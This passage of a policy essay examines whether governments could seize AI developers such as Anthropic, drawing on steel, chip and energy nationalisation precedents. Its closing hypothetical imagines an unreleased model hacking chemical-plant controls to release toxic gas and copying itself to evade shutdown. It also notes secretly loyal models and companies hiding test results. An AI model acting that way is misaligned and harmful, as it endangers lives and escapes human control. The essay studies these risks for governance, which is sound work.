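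It also left the government paying for raw materials, wages and other running costs, which had reached about £370 million by February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Talks with Jingye failed, and in May the government told a parliamentary committee by letter that the arrangement was a temporary measure and unsustainable, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). A second law, UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026), received royal assent on 15 July.

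The government took ownership of British Steel almost at once. The transfer regulations came into force before Parliament had seen them, and a minister apologised for this in the Commons on 16 July. He promised that an independent valuer would be appointed in the autumn to decide on any compensation, which he said "could be nil" (Hansard's *British Steel* (2026)).

Jingye says it has put more than £1.2 billion into British Steel (Kirka, 2026, *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity*). In a statement carried by AAP, it complained that ministers had refused to compensate it because British Steel had "no value". It has begun consultations under the investment treaty between Britain and China (Global Times, 2026, *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*).

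British precedent on compensation favours the government. When Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that the bank would get no more public support. On that assumption the shares were worthless, and both the English courts and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that valuation. British Steel was also losing money, but an AI company that private investors were still eager to fund would have a much stronger claim to compensation.

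The two steel acts apply only to companies that make steel. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers AI, but it lets ministers act only when someone takes control of a company or acquires its assets. They can then impose conditions, block the deal or reverse it. In November 2026 LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian billionaires, told the UK Supreme Court that the government owed it the market value of a broadband business the government had forced it to sell on security grounds (Law360's *LetterOne Says UK Must Compensate It For Forced Sale*). The ruling will help to show how much the state may have to pay when it forces a sale.

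The steel case is a useful precedent mainly because it shows how quickly Parliament can act. A government with a majority could pass an AI version of the 2025 act in a day, and no British court could strike it down. Judges could only declare that it breached human rights and leave Parliament to decide how to respond. The obvious target would be Google DeepMind, which is based in London and owned by the American company Alphabet.

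### Nexperia and the Dutch act of 1952

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, applied the Goods Availability Act to Nexperia, a chipmaker headquartered in Nijmegen that the Chinese company Wingtech has owned since 2019. It was the first use of the law since 1952. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers.

The minister was worried about Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who is also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*, the minister accused Zhang of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year, but normal production continued. The minister could also block or reverse company decisions that might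 harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips (Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025)).

The order went far beyond the instructions the act describes. Article 2 lets ministers tell the holder of goods to preserve them, keep them in place, or not use them up. Under the original text in the Staatsblad (1952), the official gazette, an order for military defence takes precedence over any other minister's. It is hard to find a basis in such a law for the order's ban on transferring patents and replacing staff. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked which emergency had justified it. The minister's best answer is that the act is for preparing for emergencies, and that a factory's know-how can't be recovered once it is lost.

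Critics also suspected American pressure, because just before the order the United States had extended its trade restrictions on companies such as Wingtech to their subsidiaries. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs told parliament in a letter that the minister had acted without instructions from any country.

The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, took a more drastic step than the government. In October, after other Nexperia directors had asked it to investigate, it suspended Zhang, appointed a director with the deciding vote, and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The government says this was "completely separate" from its order (Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025)). But the two overlapped somewhat, because one of the court's reasons was that Nexperia had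 broken commitments to the government.

China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Nexperia in turn stopped sending silicon wafers to its Chinese business, Asia Times reports, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended the order on 19 November 2025 as a gesture of goodwill, after a trade deal between the United States and China and its own talks with Chinese officials. Nexperia still had to report any transfer of production or knowledge between its sites.

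The court's measures outlasted the minister's. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept the administrator in place. According to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*, the chamber acknowledged that the Chinese and other parts of the company had split after the court's earlier measures, badly disrupting production. Nexperia has since sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion, accusing them of building a rival supply chain, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). A court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets in August.

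On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that fines could reach €300 million. The court-appointed officials may now look for investors to take a minority or majority stake, though they deny wanting to expropriate Wingtech. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The officials say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries.

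The 1952 act would fit an AI developer badly because it is about goods. An inquiry by the Enterprise Chamber could cover any sizeable Dutch company, whatever it makes, and a public prosecutor can request one in the public interest. But the court must find good reason to doubt how the company is being run, so a well-run company that refused to supply the army would be safe from an inquiry.

### Rosneft's German refineries

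Russia's state-controlled oil company, Rosneft, held large stakes in three German refineries before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. One of them, at Schwedt, supplies much of Berlin's fuel. As a European ban on most Russian oil approached, banks, insurers and suppliers began to avoid Rosneft's German subsidiaries.

In May 2022 the German parliament amended the Energy Security Act to let the economy ministry put companies that run critical energy infrastructure under a trustee. The ministry can do this if a company is likely to fail in its task and supplies are at risk. On 16 September it put two Rosneft subsidiaries under the trusteeship of the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy networks. Rosneft still owned the subsidiaries, but the agency took over its votes as a shareholder and could give orders to managers or replace them.

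Rosneft sued, and in March 2023 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order. The judges accepted that the business was in danger of collapse and that Rosneft might withdraw its money. They also ruled that the ministry did not have to hear the company first, because a warning would have given Rosneft time to withdraw the money. An AI company would face the same argument, since it could move or delete its model weights much faster than Rosneft could empty its accounts.

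The act limited a trusteeship to six months, but the ministry could extend it and did so repeatedly. By October 2026 the trusteeship had become open-ended, and Rosneft's suit against that change was on hold, according to a government answer reported in *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026). Four years is long for a temporary measure, but the government could reply that returning the refineries would return control of the fuel supply to a hostile state, and that expropriation, which the act also allows with compensation, would be harsher.

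Germany's Energy Security Act does not cover AI companies, but its Foreign Trade and Payments Act might. The latter lets the economy ministry intervene in individual cases to protect essential security interests. The ministry used it in April 2022 to put Gazprom's German subsidiary under a trustee after an opaque attempt to transfer the subsidiary's ownership. A foreign owner trying to move a German AI developer's model weights abroad would be a similar case, but a German-owned developer doing business within Germany would not be.

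### Orders from the European Union

The EU can require some companies to put certain orders first, much as the US does with rated orders. Under the Chips Act of 2023, the member states must first declare a crisis in the Council, which lasts up to a year. The European Commission can then tell a chipmaker to put an order for a critical sector, such as health or defence, ahead of all its other work. The price must be fair and reasonable, and the chipmaker is not liable to customers whose orders are delayed as a result. It can ask for a review if it can't do the work or the burden would be unreasonable. The penalty for ignoring the Commission's instruction can be up to 1.5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover for each working day.

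These orders bind only chipmakers that have agreed to accept such orders in exchange for special status or public money. The Council did not declare a crisis in autumn 2025, when carmakers were running out of Nexperia's chips.

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, which has applied since 29 May 2026, extends the idea to other goods but is weaker. It grew out of the pandemic, when EU member states blocked each other's supplies of masks. Once the Council has declared an emergency, the Commission may ask a company to give priority to goods in short supply. The company can refuse, but if it accepts, it must do what it agreed to and is protected from claims by other customers.

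Neither law would let a government obtain an AI model. The EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, including foreign developers that sell in Europe. The Commission can demand access to evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce serious risks, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. The Act does not let officials use the model for their own purposes. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

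For that, member states have to rely on their own laws. France has the broadest of these and is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer. Since 2023 its Defence Code has let the cabinet requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the nation. Because it covers services and foreseeable threats, this power fits AI better than almost any American statute. The state must pay compensation, and the company can go to the administrative courts.

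### China

China's 2010 National Defence Mobilisation Law applies when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. The Standing Committee of the national legislature, the National People's Congress, decides on mobilisation, and the president proclaims it. In urgent cases the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can take measures before that decision, but they must report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

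After that, if state reserves are not enough, the authorities can requisition "civilian resources", which the law defines as the facilities, equipment, sites, vehicles and other materials that organisations and individuals own or use. A data centre easily fits this definition. A company could argue in an American court that model weights do not, but a Chinese company would have little chance to do so, because Chinese law bars lawsuits over acts of state in national defence. The government must return what it has used and compensate the owner for losses. With some exemptions, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must also perform defence service when called, so officials could require engineers to keep working.

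China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies in peacetime. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with law, and article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Officers can also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and premises. Western governments often cite article 7 as proof that a Chinese company must hand over whatever the state wants.

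Lawyers disagree about whether Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services. In 2018 Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, told American regulators on behalf of the telecoms company Huawei that the law did not oblige companies to plant spying equipment, and that companies' legitimate interests had to be respected. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that the important question is whether a company could refuse a demand from the security services, and that no Chinese court would protect a company that did. Clarke's argument is more convincing, and it makes the exact wording of the statute less important than it would be elsewhere.

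China rarely seizes technology companies formally, because executives who depend on officials will usually follow an informal request. In November 2020 regulators summoned the founder of Ant Group, a payments company, who had criticised them in public. The next day the authorities halted the company's $37 billion share sale, and it later restructured as regulators wanted. State bodies hold 1 per cent stakes, which come with a board seat, in some subsidiaries of internet companies, including one of ByteDance's. Many private companies have Communist Party committees. AI services for the public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator.

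For the most capable Chinese models the army may not even need to ask, because their developers often publish the weights.

### When the weights, chips or owner are abroad

A government can send officers only to buildings in its own territory, and the useful parts of an AI company may be in several countries. What the government could get depends on which of those parts are in its territory.

If the host country has only the **chips**, because an American company rents or owns a data centre there, it gains computing power that it could use to train its own models or run published ones. The weights of a closed model may also be on the machines, but the company would probably have encrypted them and could try to delete them remotely before officials found anyone with the keys. The host would also risk losing future chip deliveries, which the United States can stop through export controls.

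If a country has a company's **subsidiary and its staff** on its soil, as Britain has with Google DeepMind, it can order the managers to hand over any model weights they can reach, even on servers abroad. The parent company could cut off their access within minutes. American export rules might also forbid the handover, so the managers would have to break one country's law or the other's. The Nexperia dispute shows this risk. In China, Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan from Nexperia and others for carrying out the Dutch measures, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026).

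A country may have a company's headquarters but not its plants, as the Netherlands did with Nexperia. It kept control of Nexperia's management, shares and business outside China, but lost control of the Chinese site that finished most of the company's products. Nexperia is now adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace that site. An AI company would be harder to split up, because the headquarters normally controls the model weights and can copy them to other servers. But a country that hosts a large data centre could still take away much of the company's computing power.

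If an AI developer has only customers in a country, that country's government can only ban its models or fine it. When the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, no British, French or German emergency law could have restored their access.

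## Would taking over an AI company work, and could it be justified?

If Congress passed a law letting the government seize Anthropic, officials could control its offices, bank accounts and contracts within a day of arriving at its headquarters. Keeping its models running safely would be harder, and training better ones would be harder still.

### The day after a seizure

The steel mills kept running after Truman seized them in 1952 because their managers and workers stayed. He had seized most of the industry, so a steelworker who quit had few other mills to go to.

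AI researchers would have less reason to stay, since competitors would quickly hire the best of them. Higher pay might not keep them. jhallard points out that Meta lured researchers with packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still hasn't caught up with the leading companies, and that senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. People like that would probably care why the government took over. Many might resign if officials wanted the uses of Claude that Anthropic had refused to allow, but stay and help if officials wanted to stop a model that frightened its own engineers.

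A small part of the staff could probably keep the existing models running for some weeks, but training new ones would depend on the people who could most easily leave. If officials relied on AI systems to do the research instead, fewer people would be left to check the systems' work.

The government might avoid some of the upheaval by taking only the shares that decide who runs the company, as Porcaro (2026) explains in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, a trust holds stock that lets it elect most of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders will get a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Neither holding carries any right to profits. By seizing both, the government could control Anthropic while leaving its contracts and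 payroll alone, perhaps for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company sought. But Porcaro expects lawsuits from the other shareholders, thinks a court might be sceptical of such a novel approach, and warns that engineers could still leave.

Hardware would be another difficulty, because Anthropic rents most of its computing, whereas the steel companies owned their furnaces. Its payments to SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month, and either side can cancel that deal with 90 days' notice, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). If SpaceX cancelled after a takeover, officials would have three months to replace the machines or find a legal way to keep them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also supply computing to Anthropic, own shares in it and compete with it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their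 online marketplaces. A botched takeover would hurt them as investors but help them as competitors, so officials couldn't count on their help. Money would be less of a problem at first, because Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

Officials would also have to guard the model weights during the takeover, when the risk of theft would be higher. Angry employees would have a motive to copy the weights, and every new manager or contractor with access would add to the risk. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. But vetting the staff and moving them to secure buildings would take much longer than a day.

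Foreign offices make this worse. Officials could send them instructions through the parent company, but the staff could resign and the host government could intervene. The safest course would be to cut off those offices' access to the model weights immediately, but researchers the government might need would lose access too.

Meanwhile, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would carry on. Customers can change suppliers fairly quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June 2026 the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. When other suppliers exist, the government has less need to seize a company only to get good AI for the military. A seizure would also do less to contain a dangerous capability, because another developer may reach the same point a few months later. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions that the government could try to stop every developer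 by using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take up all the available computing power. She notes that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

A takeover is therefore most likely to work if the government wants to stop something or briefly keep an existing service running, and least likely if it wants to stay ahead in AI.

### The arguments for taking control

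In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of government control of AI. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be leading a national project to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. He thought the AI companies would probably merge more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with the government and the cloud providers, rather than be seized. He also expected Congress to supply trillions of dollars and a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site.

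By December 2026 officials had intervened repeatedly in Anthropic's business, but the leading companies were still separate and private. Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as a prediction rather than a recommendation, but he also gives reasons for wanting a national project, and others have since added their own. Such a prediction can help bring about what it describes, because officials who expect a national project, or fear a Chinese one, have a reason to start early.

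An AI company may be unable or unwilling to stop a disaster it can see coming. Aschenbrenner argues that AI companies are start-ups under commercial pressure, and that at least some would neglect safety to win. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) cites a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ackerman finds it damning that people who believe this keep building the technology.

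The best reply is that the government could prevent a disaster without running the company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wants outside audits backed by legal liability. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she would have assessors examine the most capable models inside each company perhaps every quarter, because companies in a hurry to launch will press for rushed tests before release. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation can keep up once AI is speeding up its own development and the situation changes every week. If he is right about the speed, the government needs the power to stop a model within hours. But that doesn't mean officials should decide what the company builds, especially as he isn't confident they would be competent.

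**Theft.** *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that "all of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (by the Chinese Communist Party) and calls the situation intolerable. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes a government project necessary, because American companies' safety precautions would do little good once a less careful state had the model weights.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines this claim. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches people at all intellectual work. The paper agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also be a more tempting target, and foreign spies might attack it earlier and try harder. The government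 could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. That seems right to me as far as ownership goes, since the government doesn't need to own a data centre to guard it.

Companies that fear each other may take too little care over safety as they race to finish first. A single project could use part of its lead to solve safety problems, which separate companies could do only if they agreed to slow down together. If the government seized one company, the others would keep racing, so the argument supports taking over all the leading companies or none of them. Forethought also notes that competition can push companies to look more responsible than their rivals, and that regulation could curb the worst of the racing.

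**Democratic authority.** Aschenbrenner objects to leaving a technology as powerful as nuclear weapons to a chief executive or a non-profit board that no voter chose. Some writers on the left reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Ackerman describes the companies' leaders as oligarchs who threaten people's jobs and freedom. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls the matter a question of sovereignty and proposes using the DPA to take the companies without compensating their owners. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) makes a more conditional proposal, arguing that public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of corporate profits.

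Ackerman's method doesn't fit American law, since the DPA gives no power to transfer ownership and the Fifth Amendment requires payment. The broader argument, that a private company is an odd choice to have the final say on military AI in a democracy, is harder to dismiss. The Cairo Review describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as one over who sets those limits. But Congress can set them by law for both companies and officials. A president who took a company without asking Congress would move the decision from an unelected company to one elected official and leave out the rest of the government.

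Even people who accept the state's authority can fear how it is used. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in March 2026 to defer to the government but called its treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

Public shareholding is a milder option. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A minority stake would give the public some of the profits but little say over safety. It would also give the government a financial reason to regulate these companies leniently.

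### The arguments against

The most serious objection is that a takeover could give one president control of the strongest AI with few people able to resist. For this reason, Forethought judges, with a lot of uncertainty, that a single AI project would do more harm than good. Competing companies have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct and an incentive to sell their best systems widely, whereas a single project could keep its best systems to itself. Someone inside it could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect this. In the worst case, a small group could use such models to stage a coup and stay in power permanently.

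Aschenbrenner answers that the danger already exists in private hands, because a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He adds that the US military could already seize power by force, and that Americans restrain it through courts, elections, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, not by letting companies own nuclear weapons.

Those restraints work partly because a government needs many people to carry out its orders. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, a president needs fewer people who might refuse. A takeover would also add the model's power to the power the state already has. Aschenbrenner is right that private control is not a safe alternative, but that is a reason to limit both government and private control. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, proposes that Congress create an expert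 board with legal authority to block the training of a new model. Forethought worries that such safeguards are a matter of policy, which a powerful project could later drop more easily than it could abolish a competitor.

A takeover could also reduce the number of independent attempts to make AI safe. Companies now use different methods, publish some of their safety research and examine each other's models. A government project could copy part of this by giving separate teams separate research programmes, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests. But those teams would share leaders and a deadline, and a mistake by the leaders could affect all of them.

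China might also respond to an American project by merging its own AI developers, stealing American technology more aggressively or even blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. The best reply, from Forethought's own analysis, is that the United States could slow down later if pooling computing power gave it a bigger lead. But leaders who had justified a takeover by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

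Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with light regulation of private companies. They rate four dangers:

| Danger | National project | Light regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse by terrorists and others | Low | High |
| War | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in | High | Medium |

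These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who reject both courses and favour an international agreement to halt dangerous development. Their comparison is still useful because it considers the dangers separately. For example, a national project could keep powerful models away from terrorists without making the models any easier to control.

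The threat of seizure could make companies less honest. If an alarming test result could lead to seizure, managers have a reason not to run the test or not to record the result. Fair payment to owners, penalties for concealment and protection for employees who report problems would weaken that motive. Companies might also try to move abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the government could, without a vote in Congress, use export controls and emergency economic powers to stop them from taking money, equipment and model weights out of the country. Those powers wouldn't stop individual researchers from leaving or investors from funding new companies abroad.

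Adam Thierer objects to government control more generally. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he observes that every big technological revolution leads to calls for the state to manage or own the new technology. That history is a good reason to distrust sweeping plans, but it is little help to officials when a particular model is about to hurt people.

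### When a takeover would be easier to defend

The arguments for speed and public authority are strongest in a short emergency, and the objections grow with the length and breadth of government control. A takeover would be easier to defend if it met these conditions:

- Officials can point to a specific danger, with evidence that people outside the government have checked. A general fear of AI or of China would justify seizing any company at any time.
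- Congress has authorised the action, or officials ask it to do so at once if there was no time beforehand.
- The government takes only what it needs, and only after a milder order has failed or plainly would fail.
- Control ends on a fixed date unless Congress or a court extends it on new evidence.
- A judge can review the evidence before the government acts, or within days if waiting would be too dangerous.
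- The owners receive fair payment for what they lose, so that honest companies have less to fear from reporting a problem.
- Officials may not use the model for other purposes, copy it for themselves or give it to a competitor.

The following hypothetical case tests these conditions. One night, outside evaluators testing an unreleased model at an AI company find that it has broken into the control systems of several chemical plants and appears to be preparing to release toxic gas near three cities. A second team examines the logs and agrees. The company's managers think the model is only running a simulation and want two days to check, but the evaluators think the gas could escape by morning.

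The danger is specific, and two teams have confirmed it. Officials should first order the company to shut the model down. If the managers refuse, agents could enter the data centre, disconnect it and stop the machines. The evaluators might be wrong, but an unnecessary shutdown would set the company back a few days, while delay could kill thousands of people if they are right. That difference justifies acting on less certain evidence than a long seizure would need.

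The legal basis is the weakest part of the case for a takeover, since no current statute clearly fits and the president would probably have to rely on the emergency itself as justification. Officials should go to a judge that night if they can, or the next day if not, and tell Congress at the same time. One of the emergency bills now before Congress would, if passed, put them in a much better legal position.

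So far the government has taken over only a building. It might need more control over the company if the model had copied itself to machines that the company rents elsewhere. Officials could then take charge of the company's computing accounts and direct its engineers to help find the copies, for perhaps 14 days at most. Officials would need those engineers because nobody else would know the system as well. Most would probably cooperate to prevent a mass killing. A court could keep one sealed copy of the model as evidence. The government would pay for the lost computing time and any damage, even if it could argue that the emergency excused it from paying.

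On the tenth day, the engineers confirm that they have stopped every copy. The Pentagon asks to keep the model because nothing else it has tested is as good at breaking into industrial control systems. But the emergency that justified the government's control is over. Officials would have to return the company and seek the model through an ordinary contract or a new law. They could still forbid the company to restart the model until outside evaluators had found it safe.
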